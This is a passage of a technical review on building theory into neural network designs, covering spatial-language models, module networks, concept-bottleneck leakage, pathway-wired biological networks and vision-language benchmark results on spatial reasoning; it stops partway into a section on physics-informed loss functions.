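"Deep" here describes how fully a system analyses language, not how many layers it has. A hand-written grammar can analyse a sentence in detail but fails on sentences its rules don't cover. The statistical systems of the 1990s and 2000s could process almost any input but represented little of its meaning. Today's language models are hard to place in the table's bottom row, so the table is best read as a description of the field when Dobnik and Kelleher were writing.

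They also grade networks by how much knowledge the designer builds in, which they call "supervision", though the word usually means training on labelled examples. A fully connected network has none. Weak supervision makes certain structures easier to learn, as in convolutional networks and in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Under strong supervision, the designer supplies the structure and training only sets its parameters. The survey *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, KBANN, in which logical rules determine the network's units and connections and training then adjusts the weights. Training could refine these rules but could not produce new ones.

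### Why spatial language is a hard case

Dobnik and Kelleher's test case is language about where things are, because a phrase such as "to the left of the table" depends on several kinds of knowledge:

- **Geometry.** How well a spatial word fits depends on where one object lies relative to the other, and the fit changes gradually as the object moves. Other objects nearby can also affect it.
- **Viewpoint.** A chair on one person's left may be on another's right. "In front of the car" can mean on the side nearest the speaker or by the car's own bonnet. Linguists call the chosen set of directions a frame of reference.
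- **Function.** What objects do to each other affects which words people choose, and so does how people picture an object. "Under the water" treats water as a surface, while "in the water" treats it as a volume.
- **Dialogue.** Speakers often leave the viewpoint unstated and settle on one as they talk.

A network designed around this theory would have a module for each kind of knowledge. But Dobnik and Kelleher concede that no overarching theory explains how the factors combine. This is a serious gap in their proposal, because a designer could use existing theory to decide which modules to build but would have to guess at many of the connections between them.

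### When the layout carries the wrong theory

A network's layout can build in an assumption that helps with one task and hurts another, as it does in a convolutional network. Kelleher and Dobnik (2018), in *What is not where*, explain this kind of network with an image of 10 × 10 pixels. One unit multiplies the nine pixels in the top left 3 × 3 block by nine weights. A second unit applies the same weights to the block one pixel to the right. Covering the whole image takes 8 × 8 = 64 such units, which share just nine learned weights, leaving aside the added constant. If the 64 units were fully connected to the image, they would have 6,400 weights.

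A pooling layer usually comes next. Each of its units outputs the highest activation from a small group of units in the previous layer, often a 2 × 2 square. The output is the same whichever unit in the group detected the pattern, so later layers receive only the approximate position of an eye or a wheel. Further pooling layers make the position less precise.

The theory behind this design is that an object's identity does not depend on where it appears. This theory suits a network that recognises what is in a picture, but a network that describes where things are needs the information about position that pooling discards.

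Kelleher and Dobnik criticized the image-captioning systems of the mid-2010s, which joined a convolutional network to a recurrent language model. The convolutional network turned the picture into a list of numbers, and the language model used these to write a caption. The captions often contained correct spatial phrases, such as a dog standing "on a hardwood floor". Kelleher and Dobnik argued that the systems chose these words from learned patterns in word sequences, without determining where the objects were.

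They had noticed that the published captions mostly used "in", "on" and "at", and seldom "above" or "to the left of". Anyone can fill the gap in "a car ___ a road" without looking at the picture. Word sequences help much less with "left" and "right", because a chair can be on either side of a table and the surrounding words will be the same. They saw value in what the language model had learned, since the words that occur together reflect how people use objects, but they thought a good model of spatial language also needed geometry.

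Kelleher and Dobnik based this argument on the architecture and a selection of captions. They did not run an experiment that, for example, swapped the objects and kept everything else the same. They also allowed that a convolutional network might preserve rough positions, and *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) relied on such positions. It used a late layer of a standard convolutional network, whose five rounds of pooling reduce a 448 × 448 image to a 14 × 14 grid. That grid is too coarse to capture small changes in how well "above" fits, but fine enough to show which side of a table a chair is on. The complaint about "left" and "right" therefore applied less to convolution itself than to how captioning systems used and trained it.

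Although the captioning systems were modular, Dobnik and Kelleher place them near the phenomenological end because the modules left out an important part of the theory. Dividing a network into modules is therefore not enough to make it mechanistic, even by Dobnik and Kelleher's standard.

### Building geometry into the network

Many years earlier, Terry Regier had designed networks with built-in geometry. His approach, which he called constrained connectionism, combines units designed for a particular job with ordinary units whose role emerges in training. Regier (1991), in *Learning Perceptually-Grounded Semantics in the L0 Project*, trained a network on eight terms, including "above", "outside" and "to the left of". The network took a reference object, called the landmark, and a point as input, and had to describe the point's position relative to the landmark.

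An ordinary unit can learn a line that divides a picture in two, but the line stays put when the landmark moves. Regier made each line pass through one of five key points on the landmark: its centre of mass or a corner of the smallest rectangle around it. In effect, a unit then tests whether

*w*₁(*x* − *x*₀) + *w*₂(*y* − *y*₀) > 0

where (*x*, *y*) is the point to be described and (*x*₀, *y*₀) is the key point. Training sets the slope of the line through *w*₁ and *w*₂. If *w*₁ is 0, *w*₂ is 1 and the key point is a top corner, the test is simply whether the point is higher than the top of the landmark. When the landmark moves up, so does the region that counts as above it. Another part of the network receives a map of the landmark's interior, because a triangle and a square can have the same surrounding rectangle. Regier trained the network only on rectangles, and it applied all eight terms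 correctly to triangles.

Regier's later network, described in his 1996 book *The Human Semantic Potential*, handled short films in which one object moves relative to another. Some of its units measured angles, such as that between the vertical and a line joining the objects' centres. Others detected contact or one object being inside the other, and a third group recorded the highest, lowest and average values of other units during the film. Regier based these units on evidence about the human visual system. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, the system learned spatial terms from English, German, Russian, Japanese and Mixtec.

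The input also made the network's task easier. Hogan, Diederich and Finn (1998), in *Selective Attention and the Acquisition of Spatial Semantics*, point out that Regier labelled the objects in advance and gave the network a separate image of each. A circle drawn over a square can illustrate "above" or "below", depending on which shape is the landmark. In a cluttered photograph, a system would have to find both objects and decide which one is the landmark. Hogan and colleagues thought that Regier's design would not easily extend to such scenes.

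### "Over" and "above"

Geometry alone does not explain how people use spatial words. In experiments from 2001, the psychologist Kenny Coventry and two colleagues asked people how well sentences such as "the umbrella is over the man" described pictures. People gave higher ratings when the umbrella was keeping the rain off. This protection from the rain affected ratings for "over" and "under" more than those for "above" and "below", while tilting the umbrella affected "above" and "below" more.

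In *Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers*, Coventry, Cangelosi and colleagues (2005) built a three-part network to reproduce this pattern. Their scenes showed a container, such as a teapot, in one of six positions higher than a plate, dish or bowl. In some scenes, liquid poured from the container landed in the lower object, and in others it missed.

1. A vision module identifies the objects and represents their positions on a grid of 12 × 9 units.
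2. Recurrent networks learn to predict the next frame of the film, and so where the liquid will go.
3. A final network takes the internal activations of the recurrent networks, together with the names of the objects, and rates "over", "under", "above" and "below".

To train the final network, the researchers showed it one preposition at a time and presented the better-rated ones more often. In one scene, "above" had an average rating of 7.08 out of 9 and appeared 28 times, while "over" had 3.96 and appeared 7 times. They trained on 195 scenes and tested on another 21. The typical error on the test scenes was 0.05, on outputs that could range from 0 to 1.

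The model also led to a new experiment. Given only the first three of seven frames, the recurrent network could generate the rest of the pouring, and the final network's ratings remained close to people's. The researchers therefore asked people to judge from an early frame how much of the liquid would reach the right part of the dish. These judgements correlated with how people rated the four prepositions, which suggests that people also run the scene forward in their minds. This result supports the theory better than the low error does, because the researchers used the model to predict something about people and then tested it.

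### Assembling a network for each question

Regier and Coventry's team designed one layout for one task. Andreas and colleagues assembled a different network for each question from a stock of reusable modules. Their system answers "What colour is the bird?" as follows:

1. A standard grammar parser analyses the question. A program turns nouns such as "bird" into "find" modules and prepositional phrases into "relate" modules, and proposes a few ways of putting the modules together.
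2. A small network scores the proposals and picks one, here describe[colour](find[bird]).
3. The module find[bird] combines a learned vector for "bird" with the features of each region of the image. It gives each region *k* a weight *h*ₖ, and the weights add up to 1.
4. The module describe[colour] averages the features of the regions, *w̄* = Σ*h*ₖ*w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ holds the features of region *k*. It turns the average into a probability for each possible answer.

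If the region containing a red bird has a weight of 0.9, its features make up nine-tenths of the average, so "red" should be the most likely answer.

The rules for combining the modules come from formal semantics. A "find" module outputs a set of weights over regions, and a "describe" module takes such a set and outputs an answer, so "describe" can follow "find" but not the reverse. Longer questions use longer chains of modules. For "What cities are in Georgia?", which the system answers from a database, one module finds cities, another looks up Georgia, a third shifts the weights to things in Georgia, and an "and" module multiplies those weights by the weights for cities.

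Each training example contains only a question, an image or database, and the correct answer, with no label showing where the bird is. Ordinary backpropagation trains the modules, but it cannot train the choice between layouts, because that choice is discrete and cannot be adjusted by small amounts. Andreas and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding layouts that gave the correct answer a high probability.

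*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced an earlier version that chose its layouts by fixed rules. It correctly answered 90.6 per cent of questions about coloured shapes, such as whether there is a red shape above a circle. A conventional network scored 65.3 per cent, and always giving the more common answer scored 63.0 per cent. When trained without the longest questions, the system still answered 89.7 per cent of them correctly. This is good evidence that the theory of composition helped, because the system could combine modules in ways that were absent from its training.

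It did much worse on photographs. The assembled modules alone scored 42.7 per cent, less than the 48.8 per cent of a network that read only the question and saw no image. Adding a network that read the whole question raised the score to 54.8 per cent. Andreas and colleagues sensibly added it because "brown" is a good guess for the colour of a bear in a poor photograph. But it also let the system answer from words alone, a problem Kelleher and Dobnik had criticised in captioning systems.

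A module's name does not guarantee what it does. In the 2015 paper, Andreas and colleagues call the labels "a notational convenience" and explain that nothing initially makes the cat module recognise cats rather than dogs or couches. They expected each module to learn its function during training, because the same module has to work in many different questions. The 2016 paper notes that the behaviour of the basic functions is "itself unknown", unlike in formal semantics.

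### Training the parts separately

Dobnik and Kelleher suggest a way to keep each module performing the task that the theory specifies for it. A designer could train each module separately on its task, perhaps with its own dataset, and then freeze its weights. The frozen modules would then go into a larger system, where only the remaining parts are trained. Backpropagation still works because the error signal can pass through a frozen module to earlier parts without changing the module's weights.

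For spatial language, a designer might train one module to locate objects and another to estimate which way they face, then train a third to choose the preposition. Coventry and colleagues' model was already close to this design, since its recurrent networks learned to predict frames as a separate task and its final network used their activations.

Freezing a module keeps it from drifting away from its task, but doesn't ensure that the other parts of the network use its output as the theory intends. The activations of a module trained to locate objects may also encode what the objects are. A later part could use that information and again default to "on" for cups and tables. Passing on only the objects' coordinates would prevent this, but would also discard any useful information that the theory had left out.

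### Do current models still have the problem?

The simplest form of the 2018 complaint largely no longer applies to vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these models on three sets of questions about how objects are arranged in a single picture. BLIP-2, a leading model in 2023, averaged 46.8 per cent, while guessing would score 41.7 per cent. Two newer models scored too high to have been guessing from word sequences. GPT-5 averaged 98.1 per cent, where people are estimated to reach 98.8 per cent, and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, scored 99.4 per cent on one of the three sets.

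These models typically cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a unit of input that the model handles much like a word. The model also receives information about the patches' positions, and attention can relate any patch to any other. So engineers fixed the problem with "left" and "right" partly by dropping the assumption that position doesn't matter. The model could then learn spatial relations from data without needing a module for geometry.

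Scores fall sharply when a question involves more than one viewpoint. Deng and colleagues also showed models two photographs of the same scene and asked how the camera had moved between them, giving two possible answers. In *FrameEvidence*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked in Chinese about the same two objects in three frames of reference: the camera's, another object's and that of the whole scene. The images stayed the same, but the three correct answers were never all the same, so a model could not get all three right by repeating one answer. The other half of their test added or removed images to check whether models detected when there was too little evidence.

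| Test | Best general model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations within one picture | 98.1% (GPT-5) | 98.8% | 41.7% |
| Camera movement between two pictures | 0.66 (GPT-5) | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Single *FrameEvidence* questions | 50.0% (GPT-5.6) | 98.4% | 25.0% |
| All three frames of reference correct | 10.4% (GPT-5.6) | Not reported | 1.6% |

The scores for camera movement are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and have a maximum of 1. The human score on *FrameEvidence* comes from one person who answered a sample of the questions. The 10.4 per cent is 5 of 48 groups of questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 got at most 3. Luo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 with low reasoning effort and limited Claude's answers to 32 tokens, so both models might do better if allowed to reason more. Both developers have since released newer models.

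Other results suggest that the models often fail to work out the geometry. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.6 scored only 8.7 percentage points higher on *FrameEvidence* with the images than without them. When Deng and colleagues swapped the two photographs, which reverses the correct answer, GPT-5 reversed its answer only 59.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did well on most simple camera movements but scored 0.46 when the camera rolled to one side. It was almost always right when the prompt told it how an object had moved and that the camera must have moved the opposite way, so it could follow the rule in words but did not reliably apply it to the pictures.

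*LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on artificial scenes and found that they matched people only on the two simplest tasks, while even the best model scored near zero on several others. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained for the task did better on relations such as "left of", while general models did relatively better on vague ones such as nearness. Models with explicit parts for combining relations also maintained their accuracy as descriptions grew longer, which is consistent with the case for basing a network's architecture on domain theory.

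The best support for Dobnik and Kelleher in these tests is the system that judged camera movement most accurately. It scored 0.99, well ahead of people. One part, LoFTR, is a trained network that finds matching points in the two photographs. A standard procedure then calculates the movement from those matches using the geometry of cameras. People already understand that geometry exactly, so only the messy work of matching the images has to be learned. The system can only judge camera movement, and it needs enough matching points. On a harder set of scenes, its score fell to 0.82 at the widest angles.

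The complaint about "left" and "right" therefore no longer holds for general architectures, but the larger one about viewpoint does. It isn't clear that architecture causes the remaining problem. Deng and colleagues speculate that patches are too coarse for precise matching, but the models may instead have had too little training in comparing views. Luo and colleagues gave two open models extra training. Accuracy on single questions rose from 28.8 to 35.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent for InternVL3-8B, but afterwards neither model ever got all three frames right. They used only 576 training questions, so the result is little evidence of what training on a larger scale would achieve.

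### What a layout guarantees

A theory-based layout can make the trained network mechanistic, or make only its design mechanistic, depending on what the designer has fixed. In Regier's later network, one unit measures the angle between the vertical and the line joining two objects. Training can change how strongly that measurement affects other units, but not the measurement itself, so the trained network is certain to have a part that represents direction, as the theory requires.

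Shared weights in a convolutional network guarantee less, because they make the network look for the same pattern everywhere but leave training to decide what the pattern is. In a module network, the wiring ensures that describe[colour] receives the image only through the attention weights that find[bird] produces, but not that those weights fall on the bird. If most of the white birds in the training pictures were gulls by the sea, find[bird] could learn to put those weights on the water, and the answer would often still be right.

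Fixing more of the network in advance makes it more certain to match the theory, but it also reduces what successful training can show. Regier predicted from his model that any language with a word for "through" must also have a word for "in". Tabor, in *The Human Semantic Potential*, a 1997 review of Regier's book, objected that this follows trivially from how Regier had encoded the films and does not depend on what the network learned. Tabor is right about the learning, but the prediction can still test the theory in the encoding, because a language with "through" and no "in" would count against that theory. The test is not quite strict, because, as Tabor points out, a network with lucky starting weights could probably learn "through" without "in".

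A network's success could reveal more about the theory when the designer leaves more to training, but only if a similar network without the theory does worse. Andreas and colleagues made such a comparison with their coloured shapes, and the modular network did much better. Coventry and colleagues reported no such comparison. Their model matched people's ratings closely, but a plain network given the same films might have done so too, in which case the three-part layout would not explain the match.

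## Do theory-shaped modules do the work the theory assigns them?

Theory-shaped modules often don't do the work the theory assigns them, at least when training corrects only the network's final answer. If another part of the network can do a module's job, or the module can help in some other way, nothing in the training makes the module do its assigned task. Researchers have checked this by comparing modules' outputs with the correct values, by training networks on data whose rules are known, and by scrambling the theory to see whether the network performs worse.

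### Checking the modules one at a time

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested module networks of the kind Andreas and colleagues introduced. In its visual task, the network receives two photographs and a sentence, such as "All the dogs are black", and predicts whether the sentence is true of them. One module should find the dogs, another should pick out the black ones, and a third should count each group so that the network can compare the totals. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the right layout of modules for every sentence, so any errors inside the network came from the modules, not the choice of layout.

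A standard object detector drew boxes around objects in each photograph, and each module assigned every box a probability of belonging in its output. For 536 examples, experts marked the boxes that each module should select. The researchers compared the modules' selections with the experts' using an F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly selected boxes and missed ones. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the detector missed some objects.

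| Version of the network | Correct final answers | Match with intended outputs (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with surrounding words also hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The version with the best answers had by far the worst modules. Its counting module received the visual features of each box, so it could identify what to count without relying on the earlier modules. In one example, it correctly counted three objects although the "find" module had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities. A counting module that only adds up probabilities can't do this, because its total is right only if the earlier modules are right. It also counts an object twice if two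 boxes overlap, and counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each as one object. The third version corrects for these errors with fewer than 300 learned parameters.

The words also leaked information, because language networks represent each word in its context. The representation of "car" in "red car" already contains something about redness, so "find" could select only the red cars and make "filter" unnecessary. Hiding the surrounding words prevented this. Training "find" and "filter" beforehand on other pictures with labelled boxes also helped, which supports Dobnik and Kelleher's suggestion of training modules separately. Even with both remedies, the score was little more than half the maximum the detector allowed.

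Subramanian and colleagues also tested a network that answers questions about written passages. They measured its modules with a penalty that grows as a module puts less weight on the right words. Supplying the correct outputs for some modules during training cut the penalty from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In another version, one module could extract an answer directly, without the intermediate reasoning. Removing that module lowered the penalty from 9.5 to 6.9 but also lowered the final-answer score by 2.7 points.

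The evidence is mixed on whether networks with more faithful modules handle new kinds of questions better. When the researchers trained the text network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, with a similar split between "greater than" and "less than", the extra supervision raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. In three such tests with photographs, the more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful tended to do best. A module network's success with new combinations, such as Andreas and colleagues reported for coloured shapes, is therefore weak evidence that its modules do what their names suggest.

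### Modules for known rules

With photographs, people have to decide what the right division of labour would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this by generating data from rules they had written. In the simplest case, the network receives two numbers and the label *c* of a rule, and has to calculate

*y* = *α*𝒸*x*₁ + *β*𝒸*x*₂

where each rule has its own *α* and *β*. One rule might add the numbers and another subtract the second from the first. There were as many modules as rules, so ideally each module would learn one rule.

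Mittal and colleagues compared four designs. The first was a single large network. In the second, each module saw the numbers and the rule label and learned how much to contribute to the answer. In the third, only the rule label determined the contributions. In the fourth, the researchers assigned each module to a rule. They trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules.

They measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused. With *R* modules, and *p*(*m*) as the share of the work that module *m* does, one of their measures is

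collapse = 1 − *R* × (the smallest *p*(*m*))

which is 0 if the modules share the work equally and 1 if any module does nothing. Poor specialisation means that knowing the rule does not tell an observer which module will respond. One measure of this is

1 − *I*(*m*; *r*)/log *R*

where *I*(*m*; *r*) is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. This is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 for none.

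A network can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a network has four modules and four rules to learn. If two modules learn one rule each, a third learns the other two rules, and the fourth never responds, collapse is 1, the worst possible, but the specialisation score is a fairly good 0.25. If all four modules contribute equally to every rule, collapse is 0, but the specialisation score is a poor 1.

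The networks with assigned modules usually performed best, especially with many rules, and they also learned faster. Networks that had to learn the division were only slightly better than the single large network, and sometimes worse when there were few rules. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Performance improved slightly when only the rule label determined the modules' contributions.

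Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, the networks with learned contributions can represent everything the networks with assigned modules can, so a good solution was available that training did not find. Better-tuned training might find it, since they used generic settings, and their rules were much simpler than most real tasks. But *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of simpler linear networks, draws the same distinction, in that the design guarantees that modules can be combined but not that they specialise.

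### Separation and scarcity

Another way to encourage specialisation is to cut most of the connections between modules. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a network from two 25-neuron modules and gave each module one of two handwritten digits. The network had to output one of the digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

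They measured separation with a standard score from network theory. If *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist, then for this network

*Q* = (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*))

which runs from 0 for fully connected modules to 0.5 for modules with no link. To measure specialisation, they trained probes to read each digit from each module, disabled modules to see which digit the network could no longer recognise, and compared a module's activity when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

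Even with *Q* above 0.4, which counts as very modular, the modules specialised only weakly. All three measures rose sharply only as *Q* approached its maximum. The formula helps explain this, because it implies that about 11 per cent of the possible connections between the modules remain at *Q* = 0.4. In this network that means 69 connections in each direction, far more than are needed to carry one bit.

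When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both digits alone. Correlation between the digits prevented specialisation, because either digit then carried a good deal of information about the other. Both findings are a problem for designers of larger systems, who usually give modules plenty of capacity and train them on data full of correlations. In Béna and Goodman's example, horses tend to appear against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones.

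When each module in Béna and Goodman's networks had its own output, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context, a division nobody had planned. Béna and Goodman say this is arguably a kind of specialisation, though their measures don't detect it. They also found that specialisation changes during a run. In densely connected networks it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, so a module that matches its label at one moment may not match it a few steps later.

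Training can more directly encourage modules to specialise. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes groups of neurons compete for each input, and the groups come to respond to different classes with little loss of accuracy. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* penalises information shared between two groups. In a task with two independent memories, neurons trained without the penalty responded to a mixture of both. These methods produce specialised groups, but training still determines which group takes which role, and the roles may not match those in a designer's theory.

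### What a concept unit can carry

A concept bottleneck model gives the designer more control by assigning a named concept to each unit in one layer. The first part of the network might predict from a photograph whether a bird has a white body or a hooked beak, and the second part then predicts the species from those concepts. People label the concepts in the training photographs. If the model later gets a concept wrong, a user can correct that concept and see how the species prediction changes.

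The design is meant to make the prediction depend only on the concepts. But a concept unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can carry much more information than a yes or no. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of gulls, terns, crows and ravens, and a unit for "white body" outputs 0.9 for gulls, 0.8 for terns, 0.2 for crows and 0.1 for ravens. Every output is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, but the exact number reveals the species. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model that classifies a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit. Leakage is hard to notice because it need not reduce the model's accuracy.

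*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)/*H*(*y*))

where *ĉ* is the unit's output, *c* is the true concept, *y* is the label the model has to predict, and *H*(*y*) is the amount of information needed to identify that label. Identifying one of four equally common birds takes two bits. The true answer to "white body?" supplies one bit and the unit in the example supplies two, so its leakage is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

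Information is easy to calculate in an example with four birds but hard to estimate for real networks. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

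A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept units don't explain its predictions.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a control that is easier to interpret. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels were unrelated to the images, and retrained each model. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10 per cent on a test with ten classes. Their own model showed no sign of leakage. An existing model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second part could predict the class from the exact values of the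 concept units.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem with two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training a unit to predict its concept encourages sufficiency but does not require minimality. Passing on only rounded answers would stop the leak in the bird example, but rounded answers can still carry extra information if a unit's mistakes depend on the species.

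Removing leakage can make a model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two species differ only in their feet and no concept covers feet, a model without leakage can't tell them apart. Some designers therefore add a second route from the image to the prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that making such models rely on their concepts alone can greatly reduce their accuracy. A designer may reasonably prefer the accurate model, but then the concepts are only part of the reason for its predictions.

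### Genes, pathways and random wiring

In biologically informed neural networks, some units are named after genes and others after pathways, which are groups of genes whose products work together. A gene unit connects to a pathway unit only if a database lists the gene as a member of that pathway. This rule typically removes well over 90 per cent of the possible connections. After training, researchers rank the units by importance to find out which pathways matter in a disease.

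These networks often perform well compared with fully connected ones. The review *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* reports that PINNet, which detects Alzheimer's disease from gene activity, outperformed models without biological knowledge. But these networks also have fewer connections, and so fewer weights to fit, which helps when data are scarce. To separate this effect from that of the biological knowledge, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, randomly rewired 15 published networks, keeping the number of connections the same. They ran each version 20 times.

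| Network | Task | Real pathways | Random wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINNet | Detecting Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| P-NET | Telling primary from metastatic prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| DeepKEGG | Predicting whether cancer will return | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| PathDNN | Predicting sensitivity to drugs | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Predicting survival | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The measures differ between tasks, but higher is always better. None of the 15 networks did significantly better with real pathways, and DeepKEGG, PathDNN and MPVNN did significantly better without them. The differences are tiny, and results for some networks varied so much between runs that a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Caranzano and colleagues also suggest that the databases may explain the result, because they leave out many genes and treat pathways as fixed when cells change them. The result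 therefore shows only that these networks gained little or nothing from the pathway information, and pathways may still be relevant to disease.

The random networks also identified relevant genes about as well. Of DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 in the random version. This is not very surprising, because the inputs are real genes in both versions. But the units in the next layer of the random network stand for arbitrary sets of genes, and the network still predicts just as well. A pathway unit's usefulness for prediction is therefore not evidence that it represents the pathway.

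Other tests do show a benefit from real biology. *Gene Ontology-Guided Hierarchical Spatial Gene Expression Prediction from Histopathology Images* (2026) groups genes by known function to help a network predict their activity from tissue images. Replacing these groups with a random hierarchy of the same shape lowered the correlation between predicted and measured activity by 0.027 on average. In that system, the hierarchy determined what the network was trained to predict as well as how its units were connected. *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* (Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores on four cognitive tests from blood samples and found that biological wiring clearly helped with two.

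### Does the ranking come from the data or the wiring?

Real pathways may not improve predictions, and the importance rankings that a researcher might still hope to learn from can change when the network is retrained. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET, whose units represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, 50 times from different random weights. Its accuracy hardly changed, but many importance scores did, and in two layers the unit that the published network had ranked first usually came second. In another network, DTox, the correlation between the scores of two retrained copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98.

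They then trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly. No gene was more informative than any other, so differences in importance could come only from the wiring, yet some units consistently scored highly. When they shuffled the patients' outcomes, which left nothing real to learn, the scores still correlated at 0.48 with those from the real data. Units reached by many paths through the network tended to score highly whatever the data.

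Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for this by comparing each unit's real score with its score on shuffled outcomes. The gene for the androgen receptor, which is central to prostate cancer, still stood out, but TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, did not. When they trained P-NET on four cancers, the uncorrected rankings were suspiciously alike, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.83. The correction reduced these to between −0.02 and 0.47. The corrected rankings are more specific to each cancer, though this doesn't show that they are right.

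In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, P-NET's developers (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such rankings can be right. They altered one gene in half of a set of patient records and trained P-NET to tell the halves apart. Whenever P-NET did better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. Otherwise, its rankings were meaningless. This is good evidence for the gene scores. The test provides little evidence about the pathway units, because the developers didn't plant signals in whole pathways.

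In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the wiring instead. Their network, LEMBAS, has one weight for each known interaction between signalling molecules. They added 100 random, presumably false, interactions to each model. Training shrank these more than the known ones, provided the penalty on large weights was strong enough, so in this network the data did favour the known wiring. Nordenstorm and colleagues call the test necessary but insufficient for trusting such a model. It also can't reveal missing interactions, because training can't add connections.

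Even correct wiring would not determine what the units calculate. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* points out that nothing makes the units of these networks obey conservation or mass balance, as the substances in a cell must. A correctly wired network can therefore give its units activities that no cell could have.

### When can a module's label be trusted?

A module's label is most trustworthy when the module's operation is fixed, as with Regier's angle detectors or the counter that only adds up probabilities. If a module learns its operation, its label is more trustworthy when the module receives only the information its task requires and later parts of the network can't do the task for it. Subramanian and colleagues' original network met neither condition, because "find" had access to the surrounding words and the counter had access to the objects.

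A researcher then has to compare the module's outputs with independently labelled answers, especially in cases where a shortcut would give a different result. The rest of the network may not use those outputs, as in ECBM, so the researcher should also change them and check that the final answer changes as the theory predicts. To show that the theory matters, the network should also do better than one with the same shape but scrambled content, and the result should hold after retraining.

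A module can pass these tests for some inputs and fail them for others. In Subramanian and colleagues' most faithful visual network, the "find" module scored an average of 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data. It scored 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins.

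## How can theory enter through training data, loss functions or equations?

A designer can put theory into a network without building it into the architecture. Training can penalise outputs that break a known law, start with data simulated from a theory, or teach chosen internal states to have the effects a theory predicts. The designer can also keep a theory's equations and use a network only for the unknown quantities. Penalties and simulated data constrain the network's outputs but not how it computes them. Training on internal states constrains part of the computation. Built-in equations should also constrain it, but tests on river models show that a network can largely bypass them.

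### Penalising a network for breaking a law

Suppose a drug leaves the blood at a rate proportional to the concentration that remains. If *u* is the concentration and *k* is a constant, the law is d*u*/d*t* = −*ku*. A physics-informed neural network for this problem takes a time *t* and outputs an estimate *û*(*t*). Its loss has two parts:

loss = (1/*N*) Σ (*û*(*t*ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ)² + *λ* · (1/*M*) Σ (d*û*/d*t*(*s*ⱼ) + *kû*(*s*ⱼ))²

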